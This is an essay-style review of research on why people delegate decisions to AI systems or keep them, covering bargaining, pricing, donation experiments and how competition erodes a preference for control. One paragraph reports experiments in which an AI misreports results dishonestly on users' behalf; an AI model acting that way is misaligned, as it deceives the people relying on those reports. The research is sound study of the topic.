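In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. They found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But other researchers have found that people follow an algorithm's advice more closely than a person's. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people rely on algorithms in some settings but not in others.

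*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Both measured each participant's willingness to delegate to a human and, separately, to an AI agent. An experiment that offers only an algorithm can't show whether people who refuse it object to the machine, because they might have refused a human expert too. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for deciding oneself.

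Suppose an investor lets an AI system choose her funds only if it earns at least 130 dollars more than she would, but demands 180 dollars more from a human manager. She may value choosing at 130 dollars, but the figure could also come from overconfidence. If she overestimates her own returns by 100 dollars, choosing is worth only 30 dollars to her when the alternative is the system and 80 when it is the manager. The difference is still 50 dollars because she overestimates herself equally in both comparisons. Asking the same person about both delegates can therefore show which one she prefers, but not how much she values control for its own sake.

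Overconfidence seems to matter in hiring. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers often kept hiring decisions that an algorithm would have made better, because they overestimated their own ability. They delegated more after feedback on their errors, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics made no difference. In earlier work by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback on performance also increased reliance on AI, but it usually did not remove the desire for control.

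Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes avoiding an algorithm because you believe it is less able from disliking it however able it is. She had people online rate answers to economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. Rating an answer doesn't involve giving up a decision, so this result fits the idea that people object more to delegating than to machines.

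### Why a machine may be easier to delegate to

Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, also found that people preferred delegating to AI over delegating to a person, especially when the decision could lead to losses. They drew on research on social risk, the risk of depending on another person, who may be careless or selfish. In one of their three studies, showing how the delegate reached decisions made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI. People may suspect human delegates of bad motives and find it reassuring to see how they decide, or they may have found the human's process easier to follow.

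*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* describes a similar preference in a lending game, where lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, especially when the delegate was an algorithm, and they explained that the lender seemed to have put in little effort. Lenders may not have foreseen that the delegate they preferred would reduce repayment more.

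Someone who chooses a human adviser who consults her over an algorithm that decides alone may simply want to be consulted. To separate this preference from a dislike of algorithms, *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) varied the level of control and the type of decision-maker independently. In three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different levels of control and different benefits. Schaap and Bosse found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Both control and benefits affected which decision-maker people accepted, and their relative importance depended on the context.

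This shows that people will trade some benefits for control, but not that they value control for its own sake. A person who can veto a match on a dating service can avoid evenings with people she dislikes, so part of the veto's value is instrumental.

In an experiment with the Thurgau Institute of Economics, Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer compared two algorithms that could choose between lotteries for people. One always picked the lottery with the highest expected value, and most people delegated to it from the start. The other was designed to pick what each person would have chosen, based on their earlier choices, while avoiding clearly bad options. Far fewer people delegated to this one, and those who did were more likely to abandon it after a lottery paid nothing. A lottery paying nothing did not have this effect with the first algorithm. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not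 the main reason for the difference.

This result is compatible with a modest taste for control, even though the second algorithm was designed to carry out people's own decisions. An algorithm that chooses exactly as a person would saves her effort but gives her no better outcome, so if she places even a small value on choosing, and choosing is easy, she should do it herself. The algorithm that maximises expected value may offer her a gain large enough to make up for losing the choice. The result is also compatible with a preference for a rule that people can understand.

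### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) examined how people use AI when they can choose at every turn whether to let it help. They had 243 people play three online bargaining games each, in groups of three. Players held chips of different colours, and each knew only what the colours were worth to her. On her turn, a player proposed a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. After nine turns, players kept what they had gained. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups achieved only 53.7% of the largest possible total gain, because people tended to propose cautious, even swaps.

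In each game, all three players had access to the same kind of help:

- an adviser, which suggested a move that the player could accept or change
- a coach, which commented on a move the player had drafted
- a delegate, which made the move without giving the player a veto

All three used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions written for the game. When it played all three seats in simulations, it achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, so its advantage over people was modest. The researchers did not tell players about this advantage, and players could not see whether others were using AI.

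| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would prefer it in future games | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of proposals for which players used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's gain, in percentage points of the maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The remaining 21% of players preferred no AI. People liked the adviser best, but groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. The evidence for this gain is only suggestive. Its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The researchers also compared these groups with groups from an earlier experiment, so some of the gain could come from differences between the participants.

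Players' choices suggest a weaker attachment to control than their stated preferences do. More than twice as many said they preferred the adviser as said they preferred the delegate, but players used the delegate for nearly as many proposals as the adviser. They also did not know that the AI bargained better than people, so those who preferred the adviser may have wanted to check the work of a system they had no reason to trust. One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", which could mean that she enjoyed deciding or that she wanted to be able to catch mistakes.

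### The human filter

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. A delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged, while players with an adviser or a coach could change or ignore what the AI suggested. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller (49%) than larger (37%). Only about 30% revised their own proposal after the coach commented on it. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first answer 96% of the time.

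The results are more complicated for the value of the trades that players accepted. The table shows the two players' average combined gain per trade.

| | Proposals made with AI | Proposals made without AI | All accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser games | 3.20 | 2.68 | 2.94 |
| Coach games | 2.90 | 2.75 | 2.82 |
| Delegate games | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.20 |

The filter could explain why the coach helped so little. It does less to explain the gap between the adviser and the delegate, because trades proposed with the adviser's help were nearly as good as the delegate's. These trades account for only about 0.04 of the gap of roughly 0.25 between the two kinds of game. Most of the rest comes from proposals that players made without AI, which were much better in delegate games.

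Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everyone. Players who never used the delegate to make proposals gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than players who did use it (21.8% of the maximum group gain per player, compared with 20.1%).

But people chose whether to use the delegate, and the best bargainers may have chosen not to. Players who didn't use AI in adviser games gained nothing, even though those games had about as many good AI-assisted trades as delegate games. If good AI proposals helped everyone, these players should have benefited too. Zhu and colleagues therefore think self-selection explains at least part of the 21.6%, which was also not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16).

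Time pressure is another possible reason for the delegate's advantage. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about 10 of those to respond. With an adviser or coach, players had to read the response and act on it in the time left, whereas the delegate made the move for them.

If the benefits to other players are real, they weaken each person's reason to delegate, because a player who enjoys bargaining can keep making her own decisions and still receive better offers from other people's delegates. Her refusal would lower the group's earnings more than her own. The experiment does not show that anyone gave up money by keeping control, since players who used the delegate gained no more than those who did not.

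### Activities people want to keep

Few people care about trading coloured chips, but many care about their work, their health or their friendships. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each of the 289 American participants rated one task from each area, stating how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the averages were:

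| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

For mental health and emotional support, 32% of participants wanted the AI to do nothing, compared with 10% for travel. Full delegation accounted for 15% of answers overall and was most popular for communication, at 25%.

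People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it automated, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors. But the association was weak. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered the amount of automation people wanted by about 0.3 points, while going from no trust in the AI to complete trust raised it by about 1.9. Most of the reluctance in this survey therefore seems to have more to do with doubts about how well the AI would do the task than with the pleasure of doing it oneself.

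Enjoying an activity is also different from valuing the right to decide about it. Someone who loves cooking may be happy to let software choose the recipe, and someone who hates paperwork may still insist on choosing her own pension. The survey's main question was how much of the task an AI should do, so the answers don't separate enjoyment of the task from the value people place on deciding.

When participants described what they wanted from the AI, 77% of answers about scheduling appointments asked it to carry out the task, and one participant wanted it to ask for approval before confirming anything. For support in emotional distress, 92% of answers asked for help or advice. Only 8.8% of all answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. People may assume they can overrule the AI, or they may care less about keeping formal authority than the researchers' emphasis on it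 implies.

Participants also said they trusted human workers more than AI agents (an average of 3.4 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale). This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people delegated more readily to AI. But the survey asked about hypothetical tasks, and people may see a delegate differently when they have a real decision they want to hand off.

### Delegating a moral choice

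One would most expect people to refuse to delegate to a machine when the decision is moral, and many studies have found that people object to machines making such decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a real moral decision and the chance to delegate it. Participants chose between a 5-dollar donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a 7-dollar donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default, so choosing the supplements meant switching. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' earnings.

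Before choosing, a random half of participants could delegate to an AI, and the rest could delegate to another participant, whose own choice would be used instead. Delegating to a person therefore gave that person no extra work or worry. The researchers gave no details about either delegate's abilities, and people who delegated never learned which charity received the money.

Across two studies with 5,639 participants, people delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI. In the first study, this was true both when they chose who would receive a donation and when they chose which donation to destroy.

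In the second study, participants rated AI as more capable of making moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves that the AI is capable so that they can hand over responsibility with a clear conscience. Offering an AI delegate may instead have made participants assume the researchers thought it was competent. But that would not obviously explain why real donations made a difference, so Hüholt and Szech's explanation seems more likely.

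Other people's reactions may add to the appeal of delegating to a machine. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated were treated more leniently after a bad outcome if the delegate was a machine, but not if it was a person.

Delegating to an AI can also make it easier to cheat without explicitly telling it to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people could gain by having an AI misreport results for them. About half stayed honest when they chose the AI's training data, but over 84% were dishonest when they only had to set it a goal. People in these experiments had a reason to avoid responsibility, so their willingness to delegate is weak evidence of how much they value control when they have no such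 reason.

### Why it matters who the delegate is

In hiring, forecasting, lending and moral choices, people gave up decisions more readily to machines than to other people. This suggests that they do not keep decisions only out of self-reliance, the wish to carry out their own decision, because the investor loses her choice whether a human manager or an AI system decides for her.

One explanation is that people have a second motive, independence, which applies only when another person would decide. This would also explain why participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment paid half as much to avoid a coin toss as to avoid a stranger's choice. But Ferreira and colleagues found no such pattern with their bot, even though it picked its effort at random and so had no skill to make it attractive.

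People may also expect an AI to do better than a human known to have performed equally well in the past, because the human could be tired, careless or selfish next time. Any difference in their willingness to delegate would then be instrumental, and the intrinsic value of deciding could be the same in both cases. Responsibility could matter too, if a machine is easier to blame or less likely to judge the person who delegates.

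A fourth possibility is that people see AI as a tool, like a calculator, that carries out what they have decided, so they don't regard using it as giving up the decision. In experiments on cooperation described in RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, participants set the rules or goals that their AI agents followed, and the researchers did not consider this giving up control. A shopkeeper who tells a pricing algorithm what margin to aim for may feel that she still sets her prices. If so, self-reliance alone could explain why people delegate more readily to AI, because they feel they are still relying on themselves.

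The existing studies do not distinguish between these explanations, because most of them did not measure intrinsic value. Ferreira and colleagues came closest to measuring it, with their bot versions of the delegation game. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured a control premium against an algorithm and adjusted it for overconfidence, but not for distrust or boredom. The under-delegation that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf observed is also evidence of a control premium, but it could have several causes. Candrian and Scherer, Schaap and Bosse, and the experiment on lottery algorithms show which delegates people prefer, but not how much they value deciding in itself. The survey and the preferences that Zhu and colleagues recorded do not establish even a control premium, because people did not knowingly give up money. The donation experiments do not establish one either, because participants'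 own pay was never at stake.

The method of Freundt and colleagues could provide the missing measurement, because people offered two equally good lotteries have no reason to care how competent the delegate is. For a random half, the delegate would be a stranger, and for the rest an AI. The researchers could then change one feature at a time:

| If people delegate more to AI because of | Then |
|---|---|
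| Their beliefs about its ability or motives | They should pay the same to avoid either delegate when the lotteries are equally good |
| Independence | They should pay less to avoid the AI, but more if another participant writes its instructions |
| Seeing AI as a tool | They should pay least when they write the instructions themselves |
| Responsibility | The difference between the AI and the stranger should grow when the choice affects someone who can punish them |

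The answer would also help predict how people respond as AI improves. People who delegate because they believe the AI is competent could take decisions back after a few bad failures. Those who delegate because they don't feel they are giving anything up may not notice how much they have handed over.

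## What competition does to people who pay to keep control

Suppose that most shopkeepers in a town once set their own prices and that most of them now leave this to software. One might say that their attachment to control has eroded, but that could mean any of three things:

- Shopkeepers like control as much as before, but it has become more expensive and they no longer pay for it.
- Shopkeepers who kept control lost business or closed, and others who use the software took their place.
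- Shopkeepers stopped caring about setting prices.

A count of shops would look the same in each case, but the cases would differ if business became easier. Shopkeepers who had given up control only because it was too expensive would go back to setting prices themselves. Few would do so if the shopkeepers who liked control had already closed, and none would if shopkeepers had stopped caring about control.

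Competition can raise the cost of control and displace the people who pay for it without changing anyone's preferences. Whether using AI also weakens people's preference for control is a separate question. No experiment appears to have both varied the strength of competition and measured how much people value a decision right. The argument that competition speeds up delegation therefore relies on simple models, evidence about other tastes that cost money, and a few experiments on related choices.

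### When a firm can no longer afford the taste

As an illustration only, suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 by setting her own prices and would earn 100(1 + g) if an AI system set them, where g is the system's advantage. If her control premium is a proportion v of what she earns by deciding herself, she keeps control while g is below v. She would keep control until the system could earn her 116.70 if her premium were the 16.7% from the delegation game, or 105 if it were the 5% that people paid to choose between equally good lotteries.

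If she has no rivals, she can do this for as long as she likes, because she still earns 100 and only misses out on earning more. Rivals who delegate can use their advantage to cut prices, which reduces her earnings below 100. Suppose competition turns their whole advantage, g, into a loss for her, and she can lose at most m and stay in business. Once g exceeds m, she has to delegate or close, however much she likes setting prices. She therefore keeps control only while g is below the smaller of v and m.

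| Largest loss the firm can absorb (m) | Lets go at, if v = 5% | Lets go at, if v = 16.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 16.7% |

In the tightest market, two people both delegate at 3%, although one values control more than three times as much as the other. An observer might wrongly conclude that neither cared much about control.

Experimenters usually express the premium people place on control as a share of the payoff at stake, which for an owner is closer to profit than to sales. Suppose a shop has sales of 1 million dollars and a profit of 50,000. An owner who would give up 16.7% of her profit to keep control would pay 8,350 dollars, less than 1% of sales. Software that cut her costs by 1% of sales would add 10,000 dollars to her profit, so she would delegate even without competitors. Where profit margins are thin, a premium that looks large in the laboratory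 might delay delegation only until the software is slightly better than the owner.

### How delegators could outgrow everyone else

Now suppose that nobody ever switches. Firms whose owners keep control start with 90% of the activity in a market, firms that delegate have the other 10%, and the delegators grow 5% faster in each period. The owners who keep control begin with nine times as much activity, and that ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.05 each period. The two groups are equal when

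1.05^t = 9, so t = ln 9 / ln 1.05 ≈ 45 periods

If firms that delegate start with 10% of the market and gain 20% each period relative to firms that keep control, they will have half the market after about 12 periods and 90% after about 24. This happens without any owner changing her mind, and the firms that keep control may grow the whole time.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption about growth, because a 5% rise in profit need not add 5 percentage points to a firm's annual growth. If a firm earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests all of it, a 5% rise in profit from delegating lifts its growth from 10% to 10.5% a year. At that rate, delegators would need about 480 years to catch up. Displacement could also be faster, because customers can move to a cheaper seller within weeks and new firms may delegate from the day they open. In the model, displacement happens without any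 change in people's tastes, but the model can't be used to predict how fast it would happen.

### Whether competition drives out costly tastes

The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about discrimination in 1957. He said an employer with a "taste for discrimination" acts as if he would pay, or give up income, to avoid certain workers. *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) quotes Kenneth Arrow's later conclusion about the long run: "Only the least discriminatory firms survive." Discrimination harms the people an employer turns away, so a taste for it is morally very different from a taste for control. But in both cases an owner gives up profit to satisfy the taste, which leaves room for a rival who doesn't have it.

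*Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 1998) explains that Becker's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. In a perfectly competitive market, there must be enough potential employers without a taste for discrimination. Where competition is weaker but new firms can enter, one such employer is enough, provided that firms don't become less efficient as they grow. Where no firm can enter, a buyer without the taste may take over the existing firm and run it more profitably. Firms that delegate to AI could plausibly stay efficient as they grow more easily than most, since they can expand without finding more good managers.

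A takeover may fail, however, if the owner enjoys making decisions herself. Suppose a firm earns 95,000 dollars a year when its owner makes the decisions and would earn 100,000 with an AI system. If she values deciding at 10,000 dollars a year, the firm is worth 105,000 a year to her and only 100,000 to a buyer who would delegate, so she won't sell. An owner who doesn't enjoy deciding but hates having a machine decide in her firm can escape that by selling. The delegation game could not distinguish these two motives.

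Goldberg (1982), in *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, reworked Becker's model along these lines, with employers who favour some workers instead of avoiding others. Firms with this preference and firms without it should then both survive in the long run. Hellerstein and colleagues add that competition for customers may still force out an owner who would refuse any offer to sell. An owner who pays for control also needs her own money, since lenders and outside investors don't share her enjoyment of it.

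The evidence on whether competition removes discriminating employers is mixed. Pager used a 2004 experiment in which matched black, white and Latino applicants with equivalent invented CVs applied for the same jobs in New York. Of the 139 employers she could trace, 33 had treated the black applicant worse. By 2010, after the financial crisis, 12 of these 33 (36%) had closed, compared with 17% of the others. Differences in size, assets and industry did not explain the gap, but 12 closures is a small number. Pager also points out that employers who discriminate may make other bad decisions, for instance because they rely on gut feeling instead of evidence, and this could explain the closures. Employers who trust their gut are probably also slow to delegate to an algorithm, so this alternative explanation is relevant to the comparison with control.

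Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, found signs that competition drove out some prejudiced employers among Austrian start-ups and changed how others hired. Firms that began with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, and those that survived hired more women over time. Firms with an unusually high share of women lasted no longer than typical ones, so competition seems to have hurt only the firms with very few women.

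Hellerstein and colleagues found that among American manufacturing plants with little competition, those that employed more women were more profitable, which suggests that employers who avoided hiring women were giving up profit. They found no such relationship among plants with more competition. Becker's theory predicts this difference at any one time, since only a firm protected from competition can afford to give up profit to discriminate. But over the next five years, the more profitable plants did not grow significantly faster, and the less profitable ones were not significantly more likely to change owners. Pager thinks five years may be too short for the effects of market pressure to show.

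Firms can keep costly habits for a long time. *Recent Advances in the Empirics of Organizational Economics* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2010) attributes much of the poorer average management in countries such as Brazil and India to a "long tail" of badly run firms. If competition there has not removed these firms, it may not quickly remove firms that are managed well but slightly worse than an AI system would manage them.

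### Owners who accept lower earnings

Self-employed people may be an example of a taste for control that survives in the market. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most American entrepreneurs started and stayed in business even though their earnings began lower and grew more slowly than they could expect as employees. After ten years, the median earnings gap was 35%. Low ability did not explain the gap, and Hamilton concluded that self-employment has large non-financial benefits. If control were the only such benefit, these owners would have paid a far higher price for it than people did in most of the experiments, and for a decade. But they may also value flexible hours, the work itself or the status of having a business.

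Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found a similar pattern in owners' wealth. Households with a private business held on average more than 70% of their private-company investment in a single firm that they helped to run. Since only about a third of private firms survive ten years, one would expect owners to demand a return perhaps 10 percentage points a year higher than the stock market's. Their returns were no higher than the market's. A taste for independence could explain this, but so could optimism, a preference for small chances of large gains, or an unusual tolerance for risk.

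Both findings look weaker with better or later data. *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Kartashova, 2014) applied the same method to later years and found that private firms earned considerably more than public ones between 1999 and 2007. The puzzle seems to have depended on the very high stock returns of the 1990s. For earnings, *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) used American tax records instead of surveys. It estimated that by age 55, people who had tried self-employment earned an average of $134,000 a year, compared with $79,000 for similar people who had stayed employees. The version published in 2026 concluded that motives other than money played a limited role.

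Hamilton described the typical owner, while the tax records also show how income is distributed among owners. Among people who were self-employed for at least 12 of 16 years, about 57% earned less than comparable employees, but they received only 16% of the group's total income. So many people may well accept lower earnings for independence and stay in business for years, while most of the income goes to owners who give up no earnings. The growth model would produce roughly this pattern, although the tax records don't show that a taste for control kept the low earners' businesses small.

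Owners don't always bear the full cost of keeping control. According to *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), companies whose new chief executive was related to the previous one, to a founder or to a large shareholder were less profitable than companies that promoted someone unrelated. A family that owns 30% of a company bears 30% of the cost of keeping the top job in the family, and the other shareholders bear the rest. Similarly, a manager who refuses to delegate to an AI system may be spending mostly other people's money, so he could hold out much longer than he would if he owned the business.

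### Whether competition makes headquarters let go

There is more direct evidence on competition and delegation between people. *Does product market competition lead firms to decentralize?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2010) uses telephone interviews with plant managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries. Interviewers asked how much managers could invest without approval from headquarters, and how much say they had over hiring, new products and sales. If managers said they needed approval, interviewers asked how often headquarters gave it and asked for examples of refusals, so the answers reflect real as well as formal authority.

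Plant managers had more autonomy in firms that faced more competition, whether competition was measured by imports, by how thin profits were in the industry, or by the number of rivals the manager named. The difference in autonomy between firms with no competitors and firms with five or more was about as large as the difference between Germany and the United States.

An executive who enjoyed control but could no longer afford it would behave this way. So would one who had never cared about control, because competition can change the instrumental value of delegating. If delays cost more, letting the person on the spot decide is more useful, and if the firm might go bankrupt, the plant manager has more reason to share headquarters' goals. Bloom and colleagues also describe forces in the opposite direction. Lower margins leave managers with less to gain from effort, and more competitors give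 headquarters more firms to learn from, so it can make more decisions itself. The overall association is clear, but the survey can't show whether executives gave up something they valued.

A survey of this kind also cannot prove that competition caused the difference. Guadalupe and Wulf come closer in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* by studying a trade liberalisation that exposed large American firms to more competition. Firms responded by removing layers of management between the chief executive and division heads. But more managers then reported directly to the chief executive, who may have become more involved in their decisions.

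The results may not carry over to AI. Headquarters delegates to a plant manager largely because the manager knows things it doesn't. If an AI system gave headquarters that knowledge, this reason to delegate would disappear, and competition might then move decisions away from the plant.

### Competing against a pricing algorithm

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) gave 300 participants, competing as sellers in markets of two, the chance to delegate their pricing to an algorithm. In each round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and none would pay more than 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 points, but if one dropped to 3, she earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After every round there was a 95% chance of another, and participants played five of these games with changing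 opponents.

The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 until the rival undercuts it, then charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. Two sellers who both use it therefore earn 120 in every round. Participants saw its past performance and practised against it. A third of them had to set their own prices, a third could delegate to the algorithm for a whole game, and a third could use it as an adviser and override its suggested price in any round.

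Between 45% and 86% adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. On average, 82% adopted it when they could, compared with 53% when they had to delegate completely. Adoption fell over the five games in both groups, although in the group that delegated completely, the algorithm's users earned more on average whatever their rival did:

| Average points per round | Rival delegates | Rival sets own prices |
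|---|---|---|
| Seller delegates | 120 | 57 |
| Seller sets own prices | 95 | 50 |

The main reason for the fall seems to be the 57. In about a third of the markets where only one seller delegated, the other undercut the algorithm, charged 1 in the next round to end the punishment, and then undercut it again. The undercutter earned 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, but could have earned 120 a round by charging 4 throughout. The seller who had delegated averaged 15 in theory and 21 in practice. Normann and colleagues think the undercutters gave up money to do better than their rival. They doubt that this was shortsightedness, because participants had practised against the algorithm and knew what it did.

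Delegating was therefore profitable on average, but the delegator often earned less than the person she was playing. Competition could encourage or discourage delegation, depending on whom a firm has to keep up with. If half of all sellers delegated, the figures in the table imply that delegators would earn about 89 points on average and the others about 73. A process that rewards average earnings, like the growth model above, would favour the delegators. But when a delegator faces a seller who sets her own prices, the delegator earns 57 and her rival earns 95. Delegation would become less common if sellers copied whoever beat them, or closed when they fell too far behind a direct rival.

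The option to override made people more willing to adopt the algorithm but removed much of its benefit. When both sellers adopted it and could override it, they earned 69 points a round instead of 120. They ignored the suggestion to charge 1 at least about a third of the time, which prolonged the punishment, and often charged less than 4 when the algorithm suggested 4. By the last game, the average market price was 3.1 where nobody had an algorithm, 2.7 where sellers could delegate completely and 2.2 where they could override it. Customers gained, because the algorithm benefited sellers only by keeping prices high.

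These results do not measure a taste for control, because a participant who refused to delegate may have wanted either to decide for herself or to keep the chance to undercut her competitor. Everyone also faced exactly one competitor, so the experiment shows how people delegate under competition but not whether more competition would make them delegate more.

### Falling behind in a race

A firm that is losing might hand over decisions it would otherwise have kept. The closest experimental evidence is about risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of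 100 points. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely she was to lose all her earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held among the 338 people they analysed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. If both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This difference was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated pattern was slightly reversed, and those who were ahead chose Unsafe more often.

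The evidence is clearer that people responded to their rival's last move. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is still only an association, because both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

This experiment supports the idea that rivalry speeds up delegation, but only by analogy, because nobody in it delegated anything and the amount of competition never changed. If firms react to each other as these players did, one company's decision to let AI run its purchasing could lead others to follow before they know whether doing so is profitable. The pricing experiment suggests that rivals may instead look for ways to take advantage of the company that went first.

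### When competition would not favour delegation

A firm with a patent, loyal customers or the only shop in the village can absorb a large loss. In the threshold model, m is then higher than v, and the owner keeps control for as long as she is willing to pay for it. The plants that Hellerstein and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since employers seemed to give up profit to satisfy a taste only where they had little competition. But this protection may not last if a new firm can use AI to serve the same customers more cheaply.

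Customers may also pay extra for human decisions. If they pay a proportion c more, an owner who decides for herself earns 100(1 + c), and keeping control costs her only 100(g − c). With an AI advantage of 10% and customers who pay 8% more, the cost is 2 points, which someone with a 5% premium would accept. If c is larger than g, keeping control is more profitable, even for an owner who places no value on control itself. Becker's analysis of customers is similar. As Hellerstein and colleagues explain it, if customers care which workers serve them, prices and wages adjust and the firm's profit does not suffer.

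The size of c is an open question. The American survey described earlier found that people trusted human workers more than AI agents, but stated trust is a poor guide to what people would pay. Customers also have to be able to tell who made the decision. Someone who pays more for a human financial adviser may get advice that the adviser copied from an AI system and signed. She has then paid for the adviser's formal authority, while the system has the real authority.

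The advantage of delegating can also disappear if rivals learn how the delegate behaves. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people and were keen to exploit the machines. They warn that exploiting AI systems may become normal if rules require them to cooperate with every user. For example, if a company's purchasing system always accepts the second offer, suppliers will soon make very poor first offers.

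Predictability has advantages too. Han and colleagues describe games in which a group has to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members delegated to agents with a fixed strategy, apparently because nobody could change course halfway through. Most participants still said afterwards that they would prefer to play themselves, possibly because the gains were so unequal. The pricing algorithm was predictable in the same way, and its fixed response to undercutting made undercutting unprofitable. That would have deterred rivals who cared only about their own earnings, but many of the participants cared about winning. The algorithm also could not learn during the experiment, and a delegate that noticed the pattern of undercutting and adapted to it would be harder to exploit.

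## Whether using AI weakens the wish to decide

People who have used an AI system for months tend to let it do more without asking them, but they may still care as much about deciding. Experience could change three parts of Freundt and colleagues' condition for keeping a choice: what a person expects from the delegate, what they must give up to keep the decision, and d, the value they place on deciding in itself. Only a fall in d would mean that they care less about deciding.

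Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on her computer but needs her permission for each action. Checking a request takes her 10 seconds, and a harmful command would take half an hour to repair. If she thinks 1% of commands are harmful and that she would catch them all, each check saves an average of 18 seconds of repairs, so she checks. After a few months she lowers her estimate to 0.5%, and a check saves only 9 seconds, less than it takes. If being in charge is worth another 5 seconds to her, she keeps checking.

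She will stop checking if the value she places on control falls from 5 seconds to zero, because checking is then worth only 9 seconds, which is less than 10. She will also stop if she values control as much as before but lowers her estimate to 0.2%, because checking is then worth only 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 seconds. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

### What would count as proof

To show that using AI weakens people's preference for making their own decisions, researchers would have to measure that preference in the same people before and after a long period of delegating to AI. They would also have to choose at random who delegates. Otherwise, the people who use AI most might be those who never cared much about control.

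The two equally good lotteries of Freundt and colleagues would suit this study, because growing trust in AI would not lower the price a person would pay to choose between them. Suppose that both groups would pay 5% at the start, and that six months later the group that delegated would pay 3% and the other group 4.5%. The effect of delegating would be

(3 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = −1.5 percentage points

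The second bracket removes changes that have nothing to do with AI, such as boredom with the lotteries.

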